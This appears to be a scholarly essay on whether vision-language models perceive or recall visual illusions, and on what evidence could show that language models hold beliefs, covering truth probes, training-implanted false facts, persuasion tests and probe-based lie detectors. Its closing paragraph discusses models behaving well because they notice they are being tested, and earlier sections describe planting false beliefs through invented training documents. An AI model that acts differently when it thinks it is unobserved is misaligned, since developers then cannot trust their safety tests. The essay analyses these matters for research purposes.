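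D works for the 13 figures where the model must choose between two sides or directions. The other 12 have yes-or-no questions, such as whether lines look parallel, and reversing the inducing elements does not change the expected answer. For these, Watanabe subtracted the share of illusion answers on the controls from the share on the illusion images. He counted an effect as stimulus-driven if the 95 per cent confidence interval lay above 0.5 for D, or above zero for this difference. In the strongest setting, Sonnet with thinking, 16 of the 25 illusions met this criterion.

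Without the control images, the models would have appeared to succeed on several figures. They called the Fraser spiral a spiral even after Watanabe had removed the twist that makes its circles look like one. They also reported movement in altered versions of two motion illusions, the Pinna-Brelstaff rings and the Ouchi pattern, and a triangle in a Kanizsa figure whose notched discs faced outwards. In every setting, at least 90 per cent of answers about these four controls reported the illusion. The models apparently based their answers on the kind of figure, not on whether the image produced the effect. This is consistent with a check before the main experiment, in which the illusion and its typical answer appeared in summaries of the models' thinking before the models replied.

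The rotating snakes were the fifth such figure, but only for Haiku. Both models said that the control version turned, although people see it as still. Haiku gave the same direction of rotation for every drawing. Sonnet with thinking nearly always gave the direction predicted by the order of light and dark patches (D was 0.99 for the neutral question), so its answer depended on a detail of the image. Without thinking, its score on that question was only 0.61. A visual state that simply persisted shouldn't need reasoning to affect the answer, so Sonnet may have worked out the direction from a learned rule.

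The false statements gave another mixed result. Told that the line on the wrong side was slightly longer, the models still mostly said that the other one looked longer, with D between 0.81 and 0.87. This was not defiance, since anyone could accept the statement and still report the opposite look. The controls are more revealing. There the lines were equal and nothing made either look longer, yet when Sonnet named a side it named the one in the false statement about 84 per cent of the time. So a sentence could settle its answer about how the picture looked when the picture itself favoured neither side. (Haiku without thinking tended to name the opposite side, apparently because it took "even so" to signal a contrast.)

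Watanabe tested two models from one developer, allowed only one-word answers and collected no human data. He took the expected direction of each illusion from earlier research on people, and some of his new drawings may affect people differently.

### When recall overrides the picture

The models' correct answers about the physical facts also need checking. The lines in the Müller-Lyer drawings with fins were always equal, so a model could correctly answer "same" either by comparing them or by recognising a famous figure and recalling that its lines are equal. Watanabe also included drawings whose lines differed in length by 10 per cent, and in three of the four settings the models detected the difference almost every time, but those drawings had no fins.

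Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025) tested this earlier with "fake illusions" in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a circle surrounded by small circles looks bigger than an equal one surrounded by large circles. The fake version keeps the surrounding circles but makes the central circle that looks bigger actually bigger. For the fake illusions, people's typical answers were all correct, both on how the figures looked and on how they were. On the genuine illusions, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered both questions correctly 75 per cent of the time, compared with 62.5 per cent for people. On the fake versions of the illusions it had passed, it got both right only 14.3 per cent of the time, usually because it answered that the circles were the same size.

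That looks like recall, but the evidence is stronger for GPT-4o than for Claude 3.5, the other model tested this way. When Shinozaki and colleagues removed the surrounding circles, GPT-4o improved to 52.4 per cent. Claude 3.5 got both questions right for none of the fake illusions and only 11.8 per cent of the plain versions, so it may have struggled to compare shapes at all. The dataset was also small, with 28 genuine illusions.

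*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, with 27 illusions and 15 models. The researchers altered each original picture so that the correct answer flipped, for instance by making equal lines unequal, and made matching controls without the elements that cause the illusion. They asked each model whether the two targets were the same and also whether they were different, and counted a picture as correct only if the model answered both questions correctly.

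| Model | Illusions: original → altered | Controls: original → altered | Illusion multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.72% → 4.45% | 96.55% → 52.24% | 1.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.52% → 20.90% | 92.07% → 50.17% | 1.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.93% → 27.55% | 88.97% → 49.17% | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.52% → 50.66% | 83.79% → 61.55% | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.41% → 14.07% | 74.48% → 10.72% | 0.13 |

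GPT-5 was shown a picture with a real difference and kept giving the answer that is true of the famous figure, which is the reverse of the case of the woman with the ruler. A person might do the same if she recognised the figure, said "they're equal, it's a trick" and never looked closely.

The illusion multiplier is the fall in accuracy on the illusions divided by the fall on the controls. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 87.27 points on the illusions and 44.31 on the controls, so its multiplier is 1.97. Sun and colleagues take a value well above 1 to mean that memory overrides vision, a value near 1 to mean that the two compete, and a value below 1 to mean that the model's vision is the bottleneck. The last interpretation is too simple, because a low multiplier can have different causes. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model from Alibaba, has a low multiplier because it did badly on nearly everything except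 the unaltered controls. Haiku 4.5 has one because it did slightly better on the altered illusions, and the formula ignores the direction of the change. Haiku 4.5 was also the most accurate of the five models on the altered controls, so its low multiplier is not good evidence of poor vision.

Differences between model families also depended on which property the question asked about. On altered pictures, the inducing elements lowered the scores of Anthropic's models by an average of 25.8 points for length but only 2.1 for colour. Qwen models lost 1.1 points for length and 10.4 for colour. A single score for "susceptibility to illusions" would hide these differences.

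GPT-5 scored 52.24 per cent on altered controls, failing on nearly half of the pictures even though there was no famous figure to recognise, so recall does not fully explain its errors. Sun and colleagues report that its accuracy on these controls fell from about 70 to 25 per cent as the alterations grew stronger, although a larger difference ought to be easier to see. The controls may therefore measure something besides the ability to see a difference.

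Sun and colleagues also told the models to ignore prior knowledge and judge only by what was visible. On size illusions, GPT-5's accuracy on the altered pictures then rose from 1.98 to 65.95 per cent, but its accuracy on the originals fell from 98.35 to 14.05 per cent. They conclude that the model could see the differences all along and that the instruction switched it from recall to vision. This goes further than the results support, because a model that had simply begun to say "different" about most figures of this kind would also do well on the altered pictures and badly on the originals.

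GPT-5 still scored 100 per cent on the original controls, where equal targets had no inducing elements around them, so it had not started saying "different" about everything. But under this instruction it mostly stopped calling equal targets equal when they had fins or surrounding circles. We would expect this if the elements affected its visual processing as they affect people's, and recall had been masking the effect. We would also expect it if GPT-5 took the request for direct visual perception as a question about how the figure looks to people. Asking which target was larger, and computing D, would at least have shown whether the errors went in the human direction.

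*Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026) suggests that models recall so readily because nearly all the illusion pictures in their training data are genuine rather than altered, and come with captions that explain them. A model that was trained only on Ebbinghaus figures with equal circles could answer correctly without comparing them. This explanation is plausible, but the paper offers it as a hypothesis.

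Sun and colleagues drew alignment marks and grids over the size illusions, which raised accuracy on the originals for 13 of the 15 models but lowered it on the altered pictures for 12. Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*, edited out much of what causes the illusion. For some size comparisons, they laid a mirror image of one target over the other, so that any difference showed up as a ring. Claude Opus 4.6 then answered correctly for 90.48 per cent of 630 pictures, with special prompts and five votes per picture. Like the woman's ruler, the ring shows whether the sizes differ, but it replaces the misleading appearance, which the ruler leaves in place.

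### What the encoder holds and what the model answers

Researchers have to look inside a model to find out whether recall changes its visual representations or only its reply. Most vision-language models process the picture with a vision network, called the encoder, and produce the answer with a language model. Researchers can compare what a probe reads from the encoder with the model's answer.

*Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues, 2026) tested models with a figure they were unlikely to recognise. A short line slopes upwards inside a circle, and a column of 11 dots stands at the right edge of the picture. If the line continued, it would hit the top dot. Asked which dot it would hit, counting from the top, 131 people gave an average answer of 4.65, and only six chose the right dot. Five models erred in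 the same direction, with averages from 4.30 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 8.03 for GPT-5.5 Instant. In a separate check, four models never named the figure in 80 attempts, although three of them could usually name the Müller-Lyer illusion.

Watanabe and colleagues then examined the internals of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, whose weights are public. Its answers were off by 4.22 dots when it counted from the top. Probes on its encoder recovered the slope of the line to within 2.23 degrees on average, and the dot to within about 0.7. They conclude that the encoder represents the line correctly and the language model introduces the error.

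This argument has a gap, because a probe can recover the true slope from an encoder that distorts it. The probes were trained on 68 drawings of the same kind, with the true slopes as the target. If the encoder registered every slope as 80 per cent of its real value, a line at 23.5 degrees would come out at 18.8, and the probe would learn to multiply by 1.25 and report 23.5. The probe's accuracy therefore shows that the encoder holds information about the slope, but not whether the encoder distorts it in the same direction as people do. The probe for the dots may also extend the line, a step at which the model itself might fail.

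For the language model, Watanabe and colleagues used a logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer to show which token the model would produce at that point. They started the model's reply with "The line would hit the" and read off the probabilities of the digits that could come next. In layers 35 to 45 of 64, the correct answer, "1", was the most likely digit, with a probability of roughly 0.4 to 0.5. By the last layer, its probability had dropped to 0.04, and "5" was ahead at 0.29. The correct answer seems to form first, and then the human error replaces it.

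The correct dot was always number 1, and the middle layers may tend to favour the digit "1" anyway. When the reply started with "The topmost dot is the", "1" led in the same layers, even though that sentence can be completed without the line. Watanabe and colleagues recommend repeating the test with a line that points to a dot in the middle of the column.

The paper also compares the result to a known illusion, but the comparison is backwards because, in the paper's account, Qwen's early visual state is accurate and its answer is false.

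Telling Qwen the truth had a different effect from telling Claude. Naming the illusion or asking Qwen to ignore prior knowledge barely changed its average answer of 5.45. But when the prompt included the correct answer and a request for Qwen's own independent visual estimate, the average fell to 1.35. Watanabe asked Claude how lines look, whereas Qwen had to say which dot the line would hit. Still, even when asked for its own visual estimate, Qwen mostly repeated the answer it had been given. If it still had an impression of dot 5, its answers didn't reflect it.

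Several studies that don't use illusions also find that encoders hold information that the models' answers don't reflect. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimate that LLaVA, an open model, had encoded the evidence for the right answer in 84.4 per cent of the cases it got wrong, and Qwen in 70.0 per cent. Allowing for imperfect probes, their lower bounds are 77.5 and 61.0 per cent. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, could read the needed evidence from the middle layers of three models, but it had little effect on the output until the last layers. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) picked out cases where altering a picture changed only 2 to 11 per cent of answers. Probes on the same models' encoders could still tell altered pictures from unaltered ones with an accuracy of 0.72 to 0.79, though detecting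 that a picture has changed is easier than representing the detail in question.

*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that visual information inside one model was poorer than in the original vision network on three of six tasks, and that models with better visual information did better on perception tasks. Some errors therefore occur because the model represents visual information poorly, rather than because it fails to use the information it has.

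A model can encode accurate evidence about a picture without using it to answer a question or as a premise for anything else. In a minimal sense, this is representation without belief. But it isn't what philosophers call a seeming, because a seeming at least inclines the perceiver to believe something.

Models given a picture of one thing and a caption about another are a closer match. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) found that probes could recover both contents after the early layers, whichever one the prompt asked about. The model thus carries two incompatible contents at once, and a later step must select between them. *Seeing or Knowing?* (2026) located a similar selection, between the picture and prior knowledge, by copying activations from one run of a model into another. In all six models, copying activations in the middle-to-upper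 layers raised the probability of the corresponding answer. The six had been specially trained to follow either source on request, because ordinary models did so too rarely to study.

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) used the same technique on pictures of objects in unusual colours. Replacing the activations with those from a picture in the normal colour made models answer with the normal colour. This result is weaker than the title suggests, because replacing all of a model's visual activations with those from a normal picture in effect shows it that picture.

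### Three readings, and how to tell them apart

When Sonnet reports that the lines are equal but one looks longer, it may have a visual state that represents them as unequal and persists after it is told they are equal. It may instead have learned what people say about such figures. Watanabe acknowledges that his data can't distinguish these explanations. His direction measure rules out a preference for answering "top", but not a learned rule that people call the line with the spreading fins longer. Either that rule or a visual state would lead Sonnet to give the opposite answer when the drawing is reversed.

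For the famous figures, I think learned description is the safer explanation. The models gave illusion answers to controls that contained no illusion, the typical answer appeared in their thinking summaries, and other models clearly recall facts about these figures. Learned description explains less about the dots, because nobody seems to have told the models where the line appears to go, yet they erred in the same direction as humans. Watanabe and colleagues suggest that models absorb general human biases from the descriptions people write, in which case they would have learned the bias without learning a fact about the illusion. But all five models may just be bad at extending lines and guess near the middle of the column, which would look like the human error.

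An experiment could test whether a model's answers about how a figure looks come from its visual state or from a rule about what people say. It would use an illusion that no one has described and a probe trained to read length only from plain lines. The experimenter would apply the probe unchanged to the new figure, so it couldn't learn to correct the distortion. Suppose it reads a 100-unit line as 108 when the inducing elements are present. The experimenter could then shorten that line until the probe reads it as equal to a plain 100-unit line, at about 93 units. If the model's answers about the look come from this visual state, they should switch to "same" at about that length, while its answers about the actual lengths should still be that the line is shorter. If the answers about the look come from a rule about what people say, there is no reason to expect a switch at 93. Finally, the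 experimenter would alter the activations that the probe reads and check that the answers about the look change with them.

The measurement has to come from inside the language model, at a point where the text could already have affected it. Text usually can't affect the encoder, so the encoder's state would stay the same when the prompt states the truth about the image, even if no later part of the model used that state.

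A third reading is that the model believes something about appearances, as Glüer thinks people do. It would believe that the lines are equal and also that one looks longer. This reading is compatible with the other two, since a person can believe that a figure looks a certain way because she sees it or because she has read about it. A colour-blind man, for example, may know which of two jumpers looks red to other people. To test for such a belief, an experimenter would have to find out how else the model uses it. She could ask the model to predict which line a stranger without a ruler would choose, or to redraw the figure so that the lines look equal. She could then tell it that people had reported no difference between the original lines. A model that believed one line looks longer should use that belief in both tasks and revise it after hearing the report.

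## What this means for saying that a language model believes something

Suppose someone asks a language model whether the sentence "Paris is in Italy" is true. To answer no, the model has to work out what the sentence means. Its activations must differ from those for "Paris is in Spain", and a probe could probably identify the country from the difference. The probe would then have found the content that Paris is in Italy in a model that is about to say the sentence is false.

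The content can shape the answer without the model accepting it. If the user says that her cousin thinks Paris is in Italy and asks which phrasebook he will pack, the right answer is an Italian phrasebook. The model has to reason from the cousin's claim to answer correctly, but if it believes anything, it believes something about the cousin. So a content in the activations may be a belief, a rejected claim or somebody else's opinion. Researchers who want to find beliefs have to find something like Frege's assertoric force as well as the content.

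### Truth probes

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe what such researchers are looking for as an internal tag. The model would tag a sentence as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and use the tag to work out what to write. A truth probe is trained to read this tag. Researchers collect sentences known to be true or false, run each one through the model, and record the activations in one layer. The probe receives only those activations, and a training program adjusts it until it separates the true sentences from the false ones. The researchers then test it on new sentences.

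Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported in 2023 that probes of this kind were highly accurate. Their sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", but none with the word "not". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about the same as guessing. Training the probes on some other negated sentences did not restore their accuracy.

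A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose one activation is 1 if the city named in a sentence is in the country named, and −1 if it isn't. A second is 1 for a plain sentence and −1 for a sentence with "not".

| Sentence | Match | Form | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | True |
| Paris is in Italy | −1 | 1 | False |
| Paris is not in France | 1 | −1 | False |
| Paris is not in Italy | −1 | −1 | True |

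A probe trained on plain sentences can learn to read only the match, which is whether the words go together. It will then be right on every plain sentence but wrong on every negated one, or right half the time overall. Truth here depends on the match multiplied by the form, so a probe that just adds up weighted activations could get all four sentences right only if the model computed that product itself and stored it as a third activation.

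Large models may do something similar. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) reviews the later evidence. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark argue that in large enough models, true and false statements separate clearly along a direction in the activations. Lennart Bürger and colleagues found two directions, one that separates true from false statements in general and one that depends on whether the statement is negated. In the toy model, the product would correspond to the general direction and the match to the one that depends on negation. Friedman and Duede see no consensus on whether any of this amounts to belief.

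Researchers can easily remove one coincidence by adding the word "not" to their sentences, but others are harder. They need claims whose truth is beyond dispute, and nearly all such claims are also easy to check online and accepted by most people in the West. A probe may have learned to detect either of these properties instead. If so, it would give wrong readings on the disputed questions where people most want to know what a model believes.

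Collin Burns and colleagues did not use truth labels. They searched for a consistent way to read the model's internal activations, so that a sentence and its negation received opposite verdicts. But many readings other than the true one could also pass this test. For example, a reading of what would be true in a world where Paris is in Italy could be consistent and still be wrong about Paris.

### Whether a perception would pass the same tests

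Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for an internal state to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree. They wrote the requirements for models that process sentences and were not trying to distinguish beliefs from perceptions, but we can still ask which of the four a perception would fail.

Accuracy means that the readings are mostly right on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. It is required because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model does well. But a perception would also meet this requirement, since perceptions are mostly accurate in good conditions and explain success in the same way. For example, someone crosses a room without bumping into the furniture because she sees where it is.

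Coherence has two parts. First, the readings should be consistent even when someone rephrases the sentence, so that "the cup is to the right of the dog" gets the same reading as "the dog is to the left of the cup". A person who sees the cup and the dog takes in both facts at once. Second, the readings should work for logical combinations of sentences, which is harder for perceptions. Someone can believe that the cup is either on the table or in the kitchen, but it is hard to imagine what seeing that would be like. If perceptions are picture-like, as Block holds, they have no "or" or "not". Engineers can therefore test the argument from format by checking whether a network's state for a cat also contributes to its states for "no cat" and "a cat or a dog".

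Uniformity means that the same way of reading the tag works for cities, numbers and people. The requirement applies to the tag, not the contents, so perceptions can meet it even though a probe for seen colour would be useless for seen distance. If the brain's reality monitoring gives the same kind of verdict for cats as for stripes, that verdict is uniform but isn't a belief. A belief could also fail the requirement, since a person who stored her beliefs about cities and numbers in different ways would still have both sets of beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement because its purpose is to make beliefs easy for researchers to read.

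Use means that the model relies on the tag, in a way appropriate to belief, when deciding what to write. Researchers can test this by altering the model's activations. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's imagined cases, a model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain. If pushing its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity makes it recommend the newspaper, it was probably using that state. But perceptions also guide action. Changing the 0.62 in the robot's classifier would change its estimate of which animal is at the door, and perhaps which bowl it fills. The intervention shows that a state affects the result, but not whether the state itself served as a premise or caused another state that did. Quilty-Dunn uses that difference to distinguish beliefs from seemings.

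Friedman and Duede raise a similar problem about acceptance in Bratman's sense, which varies with what is at stake in a way that belief normally doesn't. If a model accepted a claim for the length of a conversation, it would have a state that affects its answers, fits reasonably well with its other states and could concern any topic. Current probes are too coarse to show whether such a state changes with the stakes or only with the evidence, so Friedman and Duede argue that researchers have to look inside a model and also observe what it does in many contexts.

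### One number behind sixteen answers

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) started from models' behaviour on 500 cases in each of three areas. In the first, a model read a patient's profile and judged whether he had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. In the third, it predicted which of two versions of a survey experiment would produce the higher average result.

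The model was given 16 questions about each case. Three asked how likely the outcome was, as a number, a range or a phrase such as "somewhat likely". The other 13 asked for a decision, and 12 of these came in matching sets of three. In one set, one question offered a bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one if he doesn't. Another told the model to screen him if the probability of disease was at least 33.3 per cent, and the third told it to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a needless screening. In all three, the model should say yes if the probability is above one third.

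Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single hidden number between 0 and 1 underlies all 16 answers to a case. The higher it is, the more likely the model is to say yes to each decision. Each question has its own steepness and its own threshold, the value of the hidden number at which yes and no are equally likely. Suppose a question has a threshold of 0.2, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the hidden number is one third, or odds of 1 to 2. The second odds are twice the first, so with a steepness of 3, the odds of a yes are 2³, or 8 to 1, a probability of 0.89.

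They estimated the thresholds and steepnesses from one group of cases. For each new case, they inferred the hidden number from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the same in reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5. The most capable of the nine models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the weaker ones scored considerably lower. For the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers together. The wording of the questions also tended to affect the weaker models' answers. For instance, the probability at which they took a bet was higher than the probability at which they followed an equivalent rule.

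This method may not be able to tell a belief from a perception that guides action, because it detects a common cause of many responses, and a perception can be such a cause. If 16 cat flaps, each with a different threshold, were connected to one cat classifier, the classifier's output would perfectly predict which flaps unlock, although on most theories a cat flap has no beliefs.

A known illusion would distinguish appearance from belief. If someone asked the woman with the ruler to bet on the lengths of the Müller-Lyer lines and also to report how they look, no single number would predict both sets of answers. Smolin and Wilder tried a version with two hidden numbers, and it predicted no better than one. But they never asked how a case seems as opposed to how it is, so they could not have detected a separate appearance.

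The results are more informative about acceptance. The prompts varied the stakes widely, with a missed case counting up to 19 times as much as a needless screening. The models' decisions changed with the stakes, but the same hidden number kept predicting those decisions. A steady belief combined with changing stakes would produce this pattern. But the stakes were only words in a prompt, and Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

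### Facts implanted by training

Another way to study belief is to try to create one. In *Believe It or Not: How Deeply do LLMs Believe Implanted Facts?*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave models false facts by writing a persuasive prompt, editing the weights connected with particular facts, or training the model on tens of thousands of invented documents that took the falsehood for granted. Most of the tests used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and 24 falsehoods, which ranged from plausible news to blatant errors such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance.

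They first tested whether a falsehood spread to related tasks. A model that believes cakes bake at 450 °F rather than 350 °F should use that temperature when writing code for an oven, and might expect bakeries to spend more on maintenance. They also tested whether the falsehood survived a challenge, such as a four-turn debate with another model or a warning that the model's training had included something false. Finally, they applied truth probes.

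Prompting and document training both made the models use the falsehoods in related tasks. When challenged, the prompted models often gave them up, while the document-trained models mostly maintained all but the most blatant ones. Editing the weights worked poorly throughout. Ordinary truth probes classified most of the falsehoods as true, whether they came from a prompt or from documents, and classified the facts they replaced as false. The probes therefore did little to distinguish claims that a model would soon drop from those it would maintain.

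A stricter probe, which Slocum and colleagues trained on 59 topics to separate truths from falsehoods, including implanted ones, did better when tested on a topic left out of its training. It caught most of the implanted falsehoods. Among those implanted through document training, however, it missed all the ones about events after the model's original training and three of the five about earlier news. Slocum and colleagues warn that a distinctive internal state need not mean disbelief. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected that difference.

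Robustness under challenge helps to separate belief from playing along, but it can't separate belief from perception. No debate would make the Müller-Lyer lines look equal, so by this test their looking unequal would count as one of the woman's most deeply held beliefs. Spread to related tasks distinguishes a known illusion from a belief. If she were cutting a strip of wood to match one of the lines, she would go by the ruler. A known illusion would therefore show up as a state that resists every challenge but has little influence on related tasks, and none of the three methods produced one.

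The document-trained model used the false law of gravity to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find mistakes in a text that stated it. People can be inconsistent in this way too, for example when they know a rule in the classroom but forget it in the kitchen. Neither the model's use of the law nor its rejection of it came from a sensor, so the case is closer to having divided beliefs than to seeing an illusion.

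The study closest to the example of Paris in Italy is Sutradhar and Roger's *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026). They placed a false fact in a marked section of the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. When the untrained model went along with the fact, it almost always said where the fact came from. They also used a refined version of the logit lens to count how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the model's middle layers. The count was well above its usual level when the untrained model processed answers that treated the false fact as true, and results were similar when it read only the prompt. The model therefore represented the claim while showing an internal sign of rejecting it.

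Sutradhar and Roger next trained the model on documents about thousands of invented facts, putting the relevant fact in the marked section each time. They wanted the model to believe whatever the section contained. On simple questions about new falsehoods, the share of answers that followed the falsehood without citing the prompt rose from 0.09 to 0.86. The internal sign of rejection also disappeared.

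The model may have come to accept what it reads in that section, or it may have stopped flagging what it doesn't accept, as someone absorbed in a novel doesn't keep thinking "false". Some evidence supports the second possibility, because the trained models also flagged false statements outside the marked section less than the original model did. In a further stage, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for following the falsehood without mentioning its source, and they point out that training on such a measure makes the measure harder to trust as evidence of belief. When they say that a model believes a fact, they mean only that it behaves as if it does.

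### Beliefs under pressure

Some beliefs support so many others that people keep them even when they can't answer an objection. Someone who loses an argument with a clever sceptic usually still believes that two and two make four. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) tested whether language models also keep such beliefs. It used five examples: two and two make four, the Earth is round, life evolved, people landed on the Moon and, as a less central case, Madrid is the capital of Spain.

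Eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026 each faced a series of 20 challenges, none of which contained evidence about the Earth or the Moon. Some challenges appealed to friendship and trust. Others argued that a model has only patterns from its training data and therefore can't really know anything. Every model gave in at some point. The newer ones, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted appeals to friendship better, but they tended to concede that their confidence merely reflected their training and then withdraw the particular claim.

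The scoring makes this result look more dramatic than it is. A model counted as giving way at a turn if it did so in at least one of five runs, and suspending judgment counted as much as saying that the Earth is flat. Sokol and colleagues did not put people through the same conversation, so nobody knows how many people would say something similar to end it.

A model may also be pretending. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek said the Earth was flat after the user had asked it to be vulnerable and take a risk "just between us", which sounds like an invitation to play along. Sokol and colleagues excluded answers that were openly hypothetical, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out unannounced pretence. A test from the work on implanted facts would help. A model that had really come to believe the Earth was flat should also change its estimate of how long a flight from Santiago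 to Sydney takes. GPT-4o did go on to describe a flat world, with a sun circling overhead like a lamp, but a model that was pretending could do that too.

A belief doesn't have to be a core belief, and people revise most of theirs easily. These results give reason to doubt that the models have fixed beliefs about even elementary facts, but leave open whether the models believe those facts in some weaker way.

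### Whether language models have beliefs at all

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein take belief to require both internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act on them. They think the evidence for representations is strong. One of their main examples is a small language model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

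That result alone did not show that the model used the board, because the probe might have worked out the board from a record of the moves. So the researchers edited the activations to change the colour of a square, and the model's predicted moves changed accordingly. The evidence about dispositions is weaker. Goldstein and Levinstein find the behaviour of language models in games suggestive but inconclusive, so they leave open whether the models have beliefs and desires.

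Others think the way language models work already rules belief out. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan has argued that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that what a system's training rewards doesn't settle how the system gets the reward. Evolution selected for reproduction, and people came to keep track of the truth in the process. The reply defeats the objection but doesn't establish that any language model keeps track of the truth.

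The philosopher David Chalmers has argued for what he calls propositional interpretability, explaining an AI system through attitudes such as belief and desire towards particular claims. If researchers could read such attitudes from a model's mechanisms, its behaviour would matter less as evidence. Friedman and Duede doubt that current tools can do this. They point to the Othello model, where researchers got very different results depending on whether they looked for "black" and "white" or for "mine" and "yours". A researcher who looks for belief may likewise impose her own categories on states that the model organises differently.

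Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go further and deny that a model's sentences mean anything. They argue that when a word is ambiguous, the speaker's intentions settle what she has said. If Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, she is talking about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, depending on which she has in mind. More generally, any string of letters could have meant something else, and only speakers' intentions fix its meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models lack such intentions. On this view, when a model writes "Paris is in France", nothing makes "Paris" refer to the French capital rather than the town in Texas.

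If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the sentence is neither true nor false. But it doesn't follow that the model has no beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of someone who pronounces French sentences without knowing the language. It is debatable whether the sentences mean anything when she says them, but she certainly has beliefs. The premise that models lack intentions does bear on whether they have beliefs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend it partly on the grounds that models learn from text alone, but some models now also learn from images.

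### Network, conversation or character

People who agree that a language model contains beliefs may still disagree about what has them. The same network can take part in thousands of conversations at once, and in one of them it may be playing a medieval monk who thinks the Sun goes round the Earth. The believer might be the network with its fixed weights, a single conversation, or the character the network plays. Smolin and Wilder trace these options to work by Chalmers, by Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin, and by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman.

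Smolin and Wilder found a way to measure part of the disagreement. They had two models reason about the same case five times, without asking for a number, and then sampled five probabilities after each piece of reasoning. Around half the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning also helped predict answers that followed another, though usually less well than answers that followed the same piece. So a good part of what predicts a model's answers comes from the network, and another part arises within a conversation.

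The choice affects how we describe the earlier experiments. Suppose a network says that the Earth is flat in one conversation and round in another. If the network is the believer and both statements are sincere, it has contradictory beliefs, but if each conversation has its own believer, neither believer contradicts itself. Document training changes the network and therefore every conversation, whereas a false fact in a prompt affects only the conversation it appears in.

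This also affects what would count as a known illusion in a machine. A photograph of the Müller-Lyer lines enters a single conversation, so any perception of it belongs to that conversation, while the knowledge that the lines are equal is stored in the weights. If the network were the believer and the conversation the perceiver, the case would be more like two people disagreeing than like the woman with the ruler. It would match hers only if the conversation itself drew on the stored knowledge and held both the perception and the contrary belief.

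### Errors, lies and lie detectors

When an image classifier labels a cushion "cat", it misrepresents the cushion. Calling this a false belief also makes a claim about how the rest of the system uses the output, and that claim is usually untrue for a classifier on its own. A language model might write that Paris is in Italy because its training documents contained the falsehood, because it is following the prompt, or because it encoded the right answer and failed to use it. Each case would need a different fix, and only the first looks much like a false belief.

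A liar says something that contradicts what she believes, so a model without beliefs can't lie, even when its statements are false. Smolin and Wilder note that MASK, a test of honesty in language models, depends on the assumption that the models have beliefs that researchers can elicit and compare with what the models say. The untrained model in Sutradhar and Roger's experiment had an internal sign that the claim in its prompt was false and often answered in line with the claim anyway, but it wasn't obviously lying, because it said that the claim came from the prompt.

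A truth probe could serve as a lie detector by flagging any answer that conflicts with a model's activations, but it would also flag some mistakes. The vision-language models that Veikherman and colleagues studied often encoded the evidence for the right answer and still gave a wrong one, which is a mistake rather than a lie. Suppose that out of 1,000 answers, 10 are lies and 90 are mistakes of this kind. A detector that flags every mismatch will raise 100 alarms, 90 of them false. To find the lies, an investigator would have to check whether the model relies on the encoded answer elsewhere, for instance by offering it a bet or asking the question in a setting where it has nothing to gain from a wrong answer.

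The difference between believing a claim and going along with it also matters to developers who test whether a model behaves safely. A model may behave well because it has noticed that it is being tested, and Sutradhar and Roger aim partly to make models believe that they aren't being tested. If a model only goes along with the claim that it is in real use, it may still behave as it would in a test, and developers will learn little from its good behaviour about what it does when nobody is checking.
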